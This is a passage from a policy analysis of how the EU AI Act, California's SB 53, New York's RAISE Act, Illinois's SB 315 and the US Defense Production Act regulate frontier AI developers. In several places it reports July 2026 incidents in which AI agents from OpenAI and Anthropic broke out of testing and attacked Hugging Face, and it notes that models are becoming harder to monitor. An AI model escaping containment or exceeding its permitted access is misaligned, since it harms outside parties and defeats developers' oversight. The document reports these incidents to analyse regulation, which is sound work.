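In late November, about four months after the first admission, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a report that the Commission had asked both companies for more detail. The Commission was still trying to establish how many incidents there had been. It also wanted to know where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices, and it asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

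### From a request to a fine or a recall

If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine for failing to respond, according to Euractiv. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that failing to respond is itself the breach, so the Commission does not have to prove that the model was unsafe. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million.

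The European Commission set out the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Bertuzzi (2025), in *Enforcement of AI models’ rules in preparation by EU Commission*, reported on 2 December 2025 that officials were drafting it. The Commission adopted the final version on 20 July 2026, a few weeks later than planned, and it took effect on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers did. A second set of procedural rules, for AI systems rather than models, was still a draft when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* in November.

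Under the Act and this regulation, the Commission can take several further steps:

1. It can evaluate the model, for example when a developer's answers are insufficient. It can demand access to the model's weights (its learned parameters), source code and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.
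2. It can order the developer to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, mentioned recalls in public on 11 September when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, as Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports.
3. It can open proceedings for a fine. The Commission sends its preliminary findings, and the company gets at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, plus annexes. The company can see the documents that the findings mention, while a few outside lawyers and experts whom it hires can normally see the whole file. EU judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

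In urgent cases, the Commission can impose interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This may be the Act's strongest power for acting quickly, but the Commission can't use it against a dangerous model without an apparent breach of the existing rules.

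The Commission has five years after the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. It probably could not fine OpenAI or Anthropic for the July incidents, because its power to fine began on 2 August. But it could fine them for poor safeguards that continued after that date, or for a misleading answer to its questions.

### How guidelines can bring an internal model under the Act

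The dispute over the July incidents may depend on how the Commission interprets the Act. A research model used only inside OpenAI had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face, according to the company's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). The Act's duties apply to developers that place a model on the EU market, and OpenAI had not offered this model to anyone.

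The Act's preamble exempts a developer's own model if the developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines apply the converse and treat a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

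Whether the Act covers an unreleased model then depends largely on the word "essential". Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to write most of the training data for its public chatbot. The Commission could reasonably call that model essential to the chatbot, which would bring it under the Act. A model that only runs experiments for researchers is a harder case. As developers use more AI to build their next models, how broadly the Commission reads "essential" could determine whether the Act covers many of the world's most capable systems before their release.

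Developers can also argue that the tests fall outside the Act, because it does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin reports that lawyers hold this view. The exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which does not fit well with an agent that escaped from one.

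The Commission has a better route if a model that took part was already on the market. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, was among those that broke out. Under the guidelines, the duties for systemic-risk models last for a model's whole life, starting with its main training run. On that reading, a company that tests a released model still has to control the risks of the test, and the status of the internal model matters less.

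Interpretation also affects ordinary cases. When a developer derives a smaller model from a larger one, the guidelines count the compute used for the original towards the smaller model's total, according to the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge. This widens the Act's coverage, but another part of the guidelines narrows it by generally making a company that modifies somebody else's model responsible as a developer only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than most companies would ever use to adapt a model.

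The Commission can revise its guidelines without asking Parliament or the Council, and companies generally cannot challenge them in court until the Commission applies them in a decision. But if the Commission fined a company over an internal model and the court adopted the narrower reading, the company would owe nothing and other developers would have a precedent.

### The Code of Practice and companies that refuse to sign

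The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that explains how a developer can meet its duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it that year. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The Code makes some of the Act's vague duties more exact. For example, the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the Code gives signatories five days to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach and two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. A company that has not signed can argue about what counts as undue delay.

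Officials can then add detail to the Code. One of its commitments requires signatories to decide who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal study the European Commission published in October 2026, interprets the wording of this commitment and provides a checklist for developers. The checklist is not binding, but an official could easily use it when writing questions for a developer.

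Companies that refuse to sign the Code must still follow the Act and show that they comply by other adequate means. The Commission warned in its guidelines that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. This is a sensible incentive to sign. The Code is voluntary, but it also affects companies that rejected it, since the AI Office will probably compare their methods with the Code's.

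The AI Office can encourage a revision of the Code as technology changes, which would be quicker than amending the Act. But it cannot force signatories to accept the new version, and some might leave if it is much stricter.

### Whether staff or law sets the pace

Before enforcement began, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández said in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that most of that unit have technical backgrounds. In late July, Stan gave a lower figure of 36 for the evaluation unit. Either number is small for the workload. Epoch AI had counted 33 models above the threshold by mid-2025, or about one for each of 36 people, and the 165 forecast for the end of 2028 would be between four and five each.

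The EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser. The Commission can also hire independent experts to evaluate models, or appoint members of the scientific panel without a separate selection process. But it must check each expert's ties to developers over at least the previous 12 months, and many leading experts on frontier models have worked with the companies that make them. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts for advice on evaluating systemic-risk models, which suggests that the AI Office is still working out its methods.

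The law would have allowed the Commission to move faster after August. If it had given a company two weeks to answer a first request, two weeks to answer a second, and the minimum 21 days to reply to preliminary findings, the total would have been seven weeks. Even with time for drafting, it could have fined the company before December for not answering. But nothing public suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic refused to answer, so the lack of a fine is weak evidence of a staff shortage.

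The slow second round is better evidence, because officials can write a list of questions quickly but need engineers to judge whether the answers are true. An open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, made this point about the Act's most demanding duties, which depend on what developers declare about themselves. Its signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to check claims about compute use and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

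Staffing therefore seems to limit the AI Office more than procedure does once a model is clearly covered by the Act. Extra staff would help less with models that are still in testing, because the obstacle there is the wording of the law. They also would not make it easier for the Commission to recall an American company's flagship product, which would be as much a political decision as a technical one. Lowering the compute threshold would add to the staffing problem, because the same few dozen people would have to check more models.

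## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

No California agency can change which developers SB 53 covers. The Department of Technology makes recommendations each year, but they do not bind the Legislature. New York's RAISE Act also fixes its coverage in the statute, but a new state office can make rules and can probably use them to require more disclosure.

### What California's Department of Technology can recommend

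The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists the three definitions that the department has to review and the aim of each:

- "Frontier model" now means a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and should cover models at the frontier of AI development.
- "Frontier developer" now means anyone who trains such a model, and should cover developers who are themselves at the frontier.
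- "Large frontier developer" now means a frontier developer whose group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, and should cover well-resourced ones.

The department must consider the three practical tests mentioned earlier (predictability, simplicity and outside verification), advice from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and similar thresholds in international standards and federal law. If a federal law or regulation defines the same thing, the department has to align with that definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow. A federal threshold of 10^27 would therefore push the department towards recommending a looser California law.

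The review does not cover what developers have to report. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident usually involves a death, an injury or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The only other kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer in a way that clearly raises such a risk, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. If the Legislature lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic wants, more developers would have to report incidents. But an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably still not count as an incident unless it hurt someone or did enormous damage. The department could point this out in its report, though the law doesn't require it to.

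The Legislature does not have to debate or vote on the report. If it does nothing, the old definition stays, whereas in the EU inaction lets a new threshold take effect.

### How the Attorney General lost the power to make rules

California lawmakers twice considered a stronger power. The first was in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. It would have had the state's Government Operations Agency update the bill's compute threshold by regulation every year. But the bill also covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency could not change that figure, so lowering the compute threshold would not have brought in cheaper models.

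Newsom's veto message objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, not to updating the law, and called for a framework that keeps pace with the technology. He then appointed a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In June 2025 the group recommended that policymakers be able to change both the numbers in a threshold and what it measures.

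Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, put a version of this into SB 53 on 8 July 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, includes the draft text. Until 2027, a "large developer" would be anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General's regulations would define the term, and if there were none, the old definition would continue.

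The draft also limited the Attorney General to covering "well-resourced large developers at the frontier". If smaller or less advanced developers turned out to pose a catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to send the Legislature a proposal and wait for a new law.

The committee's staff defended the power by arguing that more efficient training and the limits of compute as a proxy for danger could make a fixed threshold outdated. The Attorney General could then have switched to a measure based on capabilities or money. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and other supporters argued in a joint letter that the power followed the working group's advice. They also pointed to the limit that protected smaller developers.

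The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed the power. They accepted that the law had to adapt, but argued that:

- deciding who is subject to a law is a major policy choice that belongs to the Legislature
- the Attorney General's office had no special expertise in AI
- the draft adapted to the wrong thing, because it tied coverage to a developer's size and not to the risk of its models
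- a power to make rules every year did not guarantee a yearly review, since the Attorney General could just as easily act every five years

The last point was correct. The staff analysis described the annual update as a requirement, but under the draft the Attorney General "may" adopt regulations. The Chamber suggested that a yearly review by a legislative committee might do more to keep the definition current, but did not endorse one.

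The first objection is the most serious. Under the July draft, the Attorney General would have received incident reports, decided which companies had to file them, and sued those that did not. The protection for smaller developers reduced the risk of overreach but did not remove it, because the Attorney General could still have redrawn the line among large companies. The objections about expertise and size were reasons to choose a different agency or write a better test, but they did not show that every change needed a vote.

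Wiener removed the power in amendments dated 5 September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and dropped independent audits. The analysis repeats the July arguments for keeping the definitions up to date but does not explain why advice would do this better than regulations.

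The Governor's office probably had a large part in the decision. Adam Billen of Encode, another sponsor, said at the hearing that the final amendments came from negotiations with the Governor's administration and other interested parties, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Newsom had asked for an adaptable law, but the version his administration helped negotiate was less adaptable than the July draft. The trade groups gained less from the deal than he did. In their September letter, as the committee reprinted it, they no longer complained about delegation but still opposed the bill unless it changed further.

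The committee approved the new version by 12 votes to 1, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. The department's role is in one respect broader than the Attorney General's would have been, since it reviews three definitions instead of one and can recommend criteria based on capabilities. The department is an odd choice for the job, though, because it mainly approves and oversees the state's own IT projects.

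### From a recommendation to a duty in force

The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of reports, showed no filing as of August 2026 and lists a due date every January until 2039. Section 22757.14 sets no penalty for missing a due date.

The report will arrive at an awkward time, because Newsom's successor takes office on 4 January 2027. The proposals Newsom announced in November may lose their main sponsor just as legislators start work on them, and the new governor could veto changes that Newsom would have signed.

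Suppose the department recommends a lower compute threshold on 1 January 2027 and a legislator takes up the recommendation. Dates below that depend on the Legislature's calendar are approximate.

| Step | Ordinary bill | Urgency statute |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature receives the report | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| A member introduces a bill | By late February | 4 January |
| Committees can first act on it | By late March | 4 February |
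| First house passes it | By early June | Late February |
| Second house passes it | By mid-September | Late March |
| Governor signs it | By mid-October | Early April |
| New duty applies | 1 January 2028 | Early April |
| Total | 12 months | About 3 months |

An ordinary bill needs a simple majority in each house. It takes effect on 1 January whether the Governor signs it in June or October, so legislators gain little by hurrying. In 2025 Newsom had until 12 October to act on SB 53, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025). If a bill misses the September deadline, legislators can take it up again the next year, but it would then normally take effect in January 2029.

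An urgency statute takes effect as soon as the Governor signs it. It needs two-thirds of each house, which is 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, and it must include a statement of why public peace, health or safety requires immediate action. Under the California constitution, committees normally can't act on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, but three-quarters of a house can waive this. The final text also has to be public for 72 hours before a vote, unless the Governor declares an emergency. With a waiver and broad agreement, the process could take a few weeks.

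The state budget offers a third route. Legislators pass the budget in June, together with "trailer bills" that carry out its policies. A trailer bill that contains spending related to the budget needs only a simple majority to take effect immediately. A new threshold could therefore apply by early July 2027 without a two-thirds vote, although opponents would complain that it had little to do with the budget.

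SB 53's history suggests that the Legislature can act quickly once the key people agree. Wiener added the disclosure rules to an existing bill on 8 July 2025. The final text appeared on 5 September and became law 24 days later, and the rules took effect on 1 January 2026. Recommendations could move as fast if a legislator added them to a bill that was already close to passing.

Rulemaking by the Attorney General would not have been much faster. California agencies must give the public at least 45 days to comment on a draft. The Office of Administrative Law, which checks that regulations are legal and clear, then has 30 working days to review the final version. Regulations normally take effect on the first day of a quarter. If the Attorney General had published a draft in mid-January 2027 and left it unchanged after the comments, the rules could have taken effect on 1 July. One round of revisions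 would probably have delayed them until October. An emergency regulation can take effect within about three weeks, but the agency needs evidence of an emergency, and the rule lapses after 180 days unless the agency renews it.

So an ordinary regulation would have taken six to nine months, compared with three for an urgency statute and twelve for an ordinary bill. The main thing California gave up in September 2025 was the ability to change coverage without a legislative majority. This matters most when legislators are divided or busy, which is common when the issue is a technical number in a law few voters have heard of.

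### The one rule California can make

SB 53 does let one agency make regulations. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of critical safety incidents, can accept federal rules in place of California's reporting requirements. It works in four steps:

1. The office finds a federal law, regulation or guidance document on reporting AI incidents. The standard must be at least substantially equivalent to California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
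2. The office names the document in a regulation.
3. A developer tells the office that it will follow the federal standard instead.
4. From then on, the developer meets California's reporting duty by meeting the federal one, and it breaks California law if it fails to.

For example, California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, so the office could accept a federal rule that gave them 10 days but not one that gave them 60. If federal officials later weakened the rule too far, the office would have to withdraw its approval.

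This power is meant to spare companies from reporting twice, and the committee's staff thought it might also lay the groundwork for a national standard. It could make the law slightly stricter if the office accepted a voluntary federal guidance document, because a developer that chose to follow the document and then failed to do so would face California penalties of up to $1 million. But the office cannot use the power to cover more developers or to add anything to the safety frameworks and transparency reports that developers publish.

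### What New York's office can change by rule

New York, by contrast, added a rulemaking power after its bill had passed. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had no mechanism for updating its definitions, as the California committee's staff noted at the time. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on the condition that legislators pass agreed amendments, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The amendments replaced most of the text with wording close to SB 53. They also give rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

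The department regulates banks and insurers, so it has long experience of writing rules for large companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the new authority broad and says the department may take a leading role, as it did in cybersecurity. The authority is broader on some subjects than others. The table is based on the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

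| Subject | Can the office change it by rule? |
|---|---|
| The 10^26 compute threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold | No |
| How to count compute and revenue | Probably, if the rule fits the statute's wording |
| The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents | No |
| Extra reports or publications | Probably |
| Information in a developer's registration | Yes |
| Acceptance of federal incident-reporting rules | Yes |
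| Required safety measures, such as a shutdown switch | Probably not |

The first sentence of section 1429 authorises the office to adopt rules "to implement" the Act. Under the second, the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. The section gives three non-exhaustive examples: information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and sending safety frameworks to the office.

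The Act probably lets the office impose a new requirement itself, even though it uses the word "consider". The sentence containing that word is in a section headed "Rulemaking authority", and an agency does not need a law's permission to consider something. But the wording is loose enough that a developer facing a costly new duty would have a reason to sue. It could argue that "consider" does not mean "adopt", since the legislature used "adopt" in the sentence before, and that the Act separately requires the office to recommend changes to the law in a yearly report from 2028. On this reading, the office could study a new requirement but would have to ask legislators to enact it.

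If the broader reading is right, the office could require a developer to report what caused an incident and how it has responded. It could probably also require developers to publish the training compute of each model, so that outsiders could check who is above the threshold. The Act's penalties apply to documents that developers must publish or submit under it, so they would probably apply to these disclosures too. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

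The office cannot lower the thresholds, but it can slightly change which developers are covered by interpreting them. The revenue test counts a developer together with companies that control it or that it controls, and the Act does not define control. Suppose a developer with $300 million in revenue trains a frontier model, and a company with $400 million in revenue owns 15% of its voting shares. New York's insurance law, which the same department enforces, presumes control at 10%. If the office adopted that test, the developer would count as large because the group would have $700 million in revenue. If the office required a majority stake, the developer would not count as large. The 10% test could bring in a few companies with wealthy investors, but it could not extend coverage to a model trained with less than 10^26 operations.

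Registration gives the office another way to get information. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The Act requires the statement to include the developer's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and "all the information required by the office". The office could use that last requirement to ask for a list of frontier models, for example. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if something important changes, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. The office must also publish a list of registered large developers.

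In September 2026, Hochul suggested going further, saying the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Section 1429 would be a poor basis for such a requirement. Its second sentence covers only reporting and publication, and a rule that only implements the Act can hardly add a technical requirement that is not in it. The office could make developers disclose whether they have a shutdown switch, but making them build one would almost certainly take a new law.

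The office may also share the incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments it receives with other government bodies, and those reports stay exempt from the state's public-records law. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending them to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would give states without their own AI laws some of the benefits of New York's, and the office would not need to write a rule first.

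### How long a New York rule takes

The department does not appear to have proposed any rule under the Act by early December 2026. Its new office announced its first full-time employee only in September. The office opened registration on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. A week after registration opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

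The Act's timing may also explain the lack of rules. Section 1429 takes effect with the rest of the law on 1 January. New York laws often let an agency adopt rules before the law takes effect, but the RAISE amendments have no such clause. The department could still have published a draft early, though a cautious agency might prefer to wait.

For an ordinary rule, the department publishes a proposal in the *State Register*, a weekly official journal, and waits at least 60 days for comments. If it then makes substantial changes, it must allow another 45 days. The rule takes effect when the department publishes a notice of adoption, unless it sets a later date. A proposal submitted on 4 January 2027 would appear around 20 January, and the comment period would end in late March. The rule could take effect in April, or in the summer if the department made substantial changes. But a new office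 would also need several months to write the proposal, so late 2027 is a more realistic date for its first important rule.

An emergency rule takes effect on the day the department files it. The department must show that protecting public health, safety or general welfare cannot wait for the usual comment period. The rule lasts up to 90 days, and the department can renew it for up to 60 days at a time while it completes the ordinary process. After a serious incident, an emergency rule could quickly require follow-up reports from every developer. A routine change to a form would be much harder to justify as an emergency, and the office still could not use an emergency rule to alter the thresholds.

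New York's legislature could change the thresholds quickly. It can make a law take effect at once without the two-thirds vote that California requires. Members normally have three days to read a bill, but the governor can waive that period. Legislators introduced the RAISE amendments on 6 January 2026 and passed them on 11 March, and Hochul signed them on 27 March, 80 days after their introduction. A deal was already in place, but 80 days is still less time than the department would realistically need to write and finish its first major rule. Delegation will therefore save time in New York mainly on matters that legislators would not otherwise get to.

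### What Illinois's SB 315 may leave to an agency

Illinois has the newest of the three laws, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. Public discussion of the law has focused on the audits, which begin in 2028, rather than on rulemaking, so it isn't safe to assume that an Illinois agency can change which developers are covered or what they must disclose.

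Audits need detailed rules on who is independent enough to audit a developer, what the auditor must check and how much of the result the public can see. If a statute leaves those questions open and authorises an agency to answer them, the agency can affect disclosure a great deal without changing a compute threshold. Without that authorisation, auditors and developers will settle most of them in private contracts.

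In Illinois, unlike in California and New York, a committee of legislators could also block any rule. The agency first takes public comments for at least 45 days, then sends the rule to the Joint Committee on Administrative Rules, which normally has up to 45 days to review it. The whole process takes at least two to three months. The committee's veto resembles the one that the European Parliament and the Council have over delegated acts, but it requires the votes of only eight of the committee's 12 members. An emergency rule can apply immediately but lasts no more than 150 days.

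The Illinois legislature can also act quickly in the spring. A bill that passes by 31 May needs only a simple majority to take effect as soon as the governor signs it. A bill that passes later needs three-fifths of each house to take effect before the following June. The legislature could therefore fix a threshold within weeks if it proved badly wrong in April 2027, but if the problem emerged in July, the fix might have to wait almost a year. Federal attempts to override state AI laws could make these powers irrelevant in all three states.

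## The Defense Production Act and the 2023 US reporting duties

In October 2023, without an AI disclosure law from Congress, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep the military supplied, to create federal reporting duties for AI developers. In Executive Order 14110, he directed the Commerce Department to collect the information. The department sent out one compulsory survey and drafted a rule for regular reports, but President Trump revoked the order before the rule was final.

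### What section 705 allows

Congress passed the Act during the Korean War. Its best-known powers let the President make companies fill government orders first and pay for new production capacity. Section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" if necessary or appropriate for administering the Act. The President can also inspect people's premises, take sworn testimony and require people to keep records.

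In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The government usually conducts these studies by sending a compulsory questionnaire, called an industrial base survey, to the companies in one industry.

"National defense" has a much wider meaning in the Act than in ordinary speech, and includes energy production, homeland security, stockpiling and space. Congress has also added some emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

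Section 705 does have limits:

- Someone with the authority to do so must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it starts.
- The government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.
- If a company asks for confidentiality, officials can't publish its answers unless the President decides that secrecy would harm the national defense.

A person who wilfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a large AI developer, but the executive responsible for the answers might worry about prison. A court can order a company that ignores a subpoena to comply, and punish it for contempt if it still refuses.

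Because of the confidentiality rule, a federal survey under section 705 would give information to the government but not to the public or outside researchers. New York's new AI office, by contrast, can probably require developers to publish more.

A 2012 executive order delegated this presidential power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as BIS explained in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal. BIS is best known for controlling exports, but it also runs the surveys. It already had regulations for them, so it could question AI companies without writing a new rule.

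### What the order required

Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups. The first was companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", its term for large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour.

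Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

The order's numerical thresholds applied only until the Secretary of Commerce set new ones. The order required the Secretary to define the technical conditions for reporting, after consulting other departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. The President created this amendment power without going through Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress could have overturned an update by fast-track resolution, but the President could have vetoed the resolution. California and New York later put the same 10^26 figure in statutes, where no agency can change it.

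BIS suggested its first changes in the proposed rule of September 2024.

| Condition | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, most models | More than 10^26 operations | No change |
| Training compute, models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's maximum speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 |
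| Speed of the cluster's network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 |
| Cluster's location | A single data centre | No condition |

Requiring a faster network would have excluded some clusters, while dropping the single-site condition would have added clusters spread across several data centres. The second change probably mattered more, because developers have begun to link distant sites for a single training run.

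A cluster at the threshold would have about 100,000 chips if each could perform 10^15 operations per second. If the chips averaged 40% of their top speed, the cluster would pass 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Officials would therefore have learned from the cluster reports who could train a model above the compute threshold, even if the owner had announced no plan to do so.

### 448 days from order to revocation

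| Date | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the order | 0 |
| 26 January 2024 | BIS sends its first AI survey | 88 |
| 11 September 2024 | BIS publishes the proposed rule | 317 |
| 11 October 2024 | Public comments close | 347 |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the order | 448 |

BIS sent the survey two days before the order's deadline to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use models. Three days later, Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that AI companies would begin sending the government their safety test results. This was very fast for a new federal duty, and was possible because the statute, the delegation and the survey regulations already existed. The answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much the government learned from them.

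The order also called for ongoing reports, which a single survey could not provide. BIS spent another 229 days preparing a rule for regular reports, then gave the public 30 days to comment. The government's internal work before releasing a draft took longer than the comment period, as it probably would for a change to the European threshold.

BIS then had 101 days to read the comments and finish the rule before the change of president, but it never issued a final version. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his new AI policy. A proposed rule isn't binding, so companies had no duties under it, and it makes little difference whether BIS formally withdrew it.

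The revocation did not affect section 705 or the 2012 delegation, so BIS could legally have carried on, though it would have had to rewrite the draft, which took much of its content from the revoked order. But BIS answers to the President, and the new President had just cancelled the instruction to collect the information.

A final rule would have been harder to undo. The new administration could have stopped enforcing it at once, but repealing it would have required another rule, normally with its own comment period. If BIS had published its draft in the spring of 2024, the reporting duties would probably have been in force on inauguration day.

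### How the proposed rule would have worked

Suppose a company planned in April to start a training run of more than 10^26 operations in August. Under the draft in the Federal Register, the process would have gone as follows:

1. The company emails BIS by 15 April to say that it plans the run. Notices are due every January, April, July and October and cover plans for the next six months.
2. BIS sends the company questions, and the company has 30 days to answer all of them.
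3. If the answers are incomplete, BIS returns them and the company has 14 days to complete them. BIS can repeat this step as often as it needs to.
4. If BIS wants an answer clarified, the company has seven days to respond but can ask for more time.

If BIS sent its questions on 22 April, the answers would be due on 22 May. If it sent follow-up questions on 1 June, it would have the answers by 8 June, about two months before training began. A company with nothing more to report would still have had to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters, so BIS would have noticed if a company stopped responding.

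The notice requirement depended only on compute, so a company could not have avoided it by arguing that its model was harmless, even though the order's definition of a dual-use model depended on how dangerous the model was.

The questions had to cover the topics listed in the executive order: training plans and the security of training, the ownership and protection of model weights, red-team results, and other matters of safety, reliability or national security. BIS was particularly interested in tests of whether a model could help people make biological weapons, find and exploit flaws in software, or copy itself.

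But the draft also said that the questions "may not be limited to" these topics, so BIS could have changed what every covered developer had to disclose just by changing the questions it emailed. For example, if the rule had been in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, BIS could have asked every developer in the next round how it isolates agents during tests. California would need a new law to add that question to its incident reports.

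Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people needs approval from the White House budget office, usually after public notices of 60 and 30 days. BIS planned to rely on its existing approval for industrial base surveys, which allows the questions to vary by industry, so new AI questions would probably not have needed another round of public notice.

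Changing the compute thresholds would have been harder. The draft put the 10^26 and 10^20 figures in the text of the regulation, so BIS would have had to amend the regulation under the Defense Production Act's own procedure, which requires at least 30 days of public comment. In urgent circumstances, an agency can issue a temporary rule first and take comments afterwards.

The Interior Department recently took a similar shortcut under another part of the Act. Its *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026) is an interim final rule, meaning one that takes effect before the public has commented. It took effect on publication on 4 December 2026, with 60 days for comments afterwards. But the department based the rule on existing Energy Department regulations, with only minor edits. BIS would have found it harder to justify issuing a new AI threshold this way.

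The draft also specified how to count operations. AI chips mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a third, and BIS said each of these steps should count as two operations. A company that counted each as one would have reported a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations as 6 × 10^25, well below the threshold.

BIS also did not explain in its draft whether a company had to add up the compute from separate stages of training for the same model, although its definition of training included reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning. SB 53 does require this, and adding the stages together can determine whether a developer has to report.

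BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them large. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each for 15 companies. Even a few full-time employees per company would have been a small expense compared with a training run above the thresholds. The rule would have covered Americans, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States, but not a Chinese or French developer working entirely abroad.

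### What Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to change

In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) read the public comments on the draft rule and found that none of the leading developers who commented objected to compulsory reporting itself. Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thought the rule was a sensible first step.

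Anthropic asked BIS to:

- require notices twice a year instead of four times
- give companies longer to answer
- adjust some definitions
- keep the answers secure

If notices had been required twice a year instead of quarterly, BIS could have learned of some training runs only after they started. For example, with notices due only in January and July, a company that decided in February to start a run in May would first have reported it in July, two months after training began. With quarterly notices, BIS would have heard in April.

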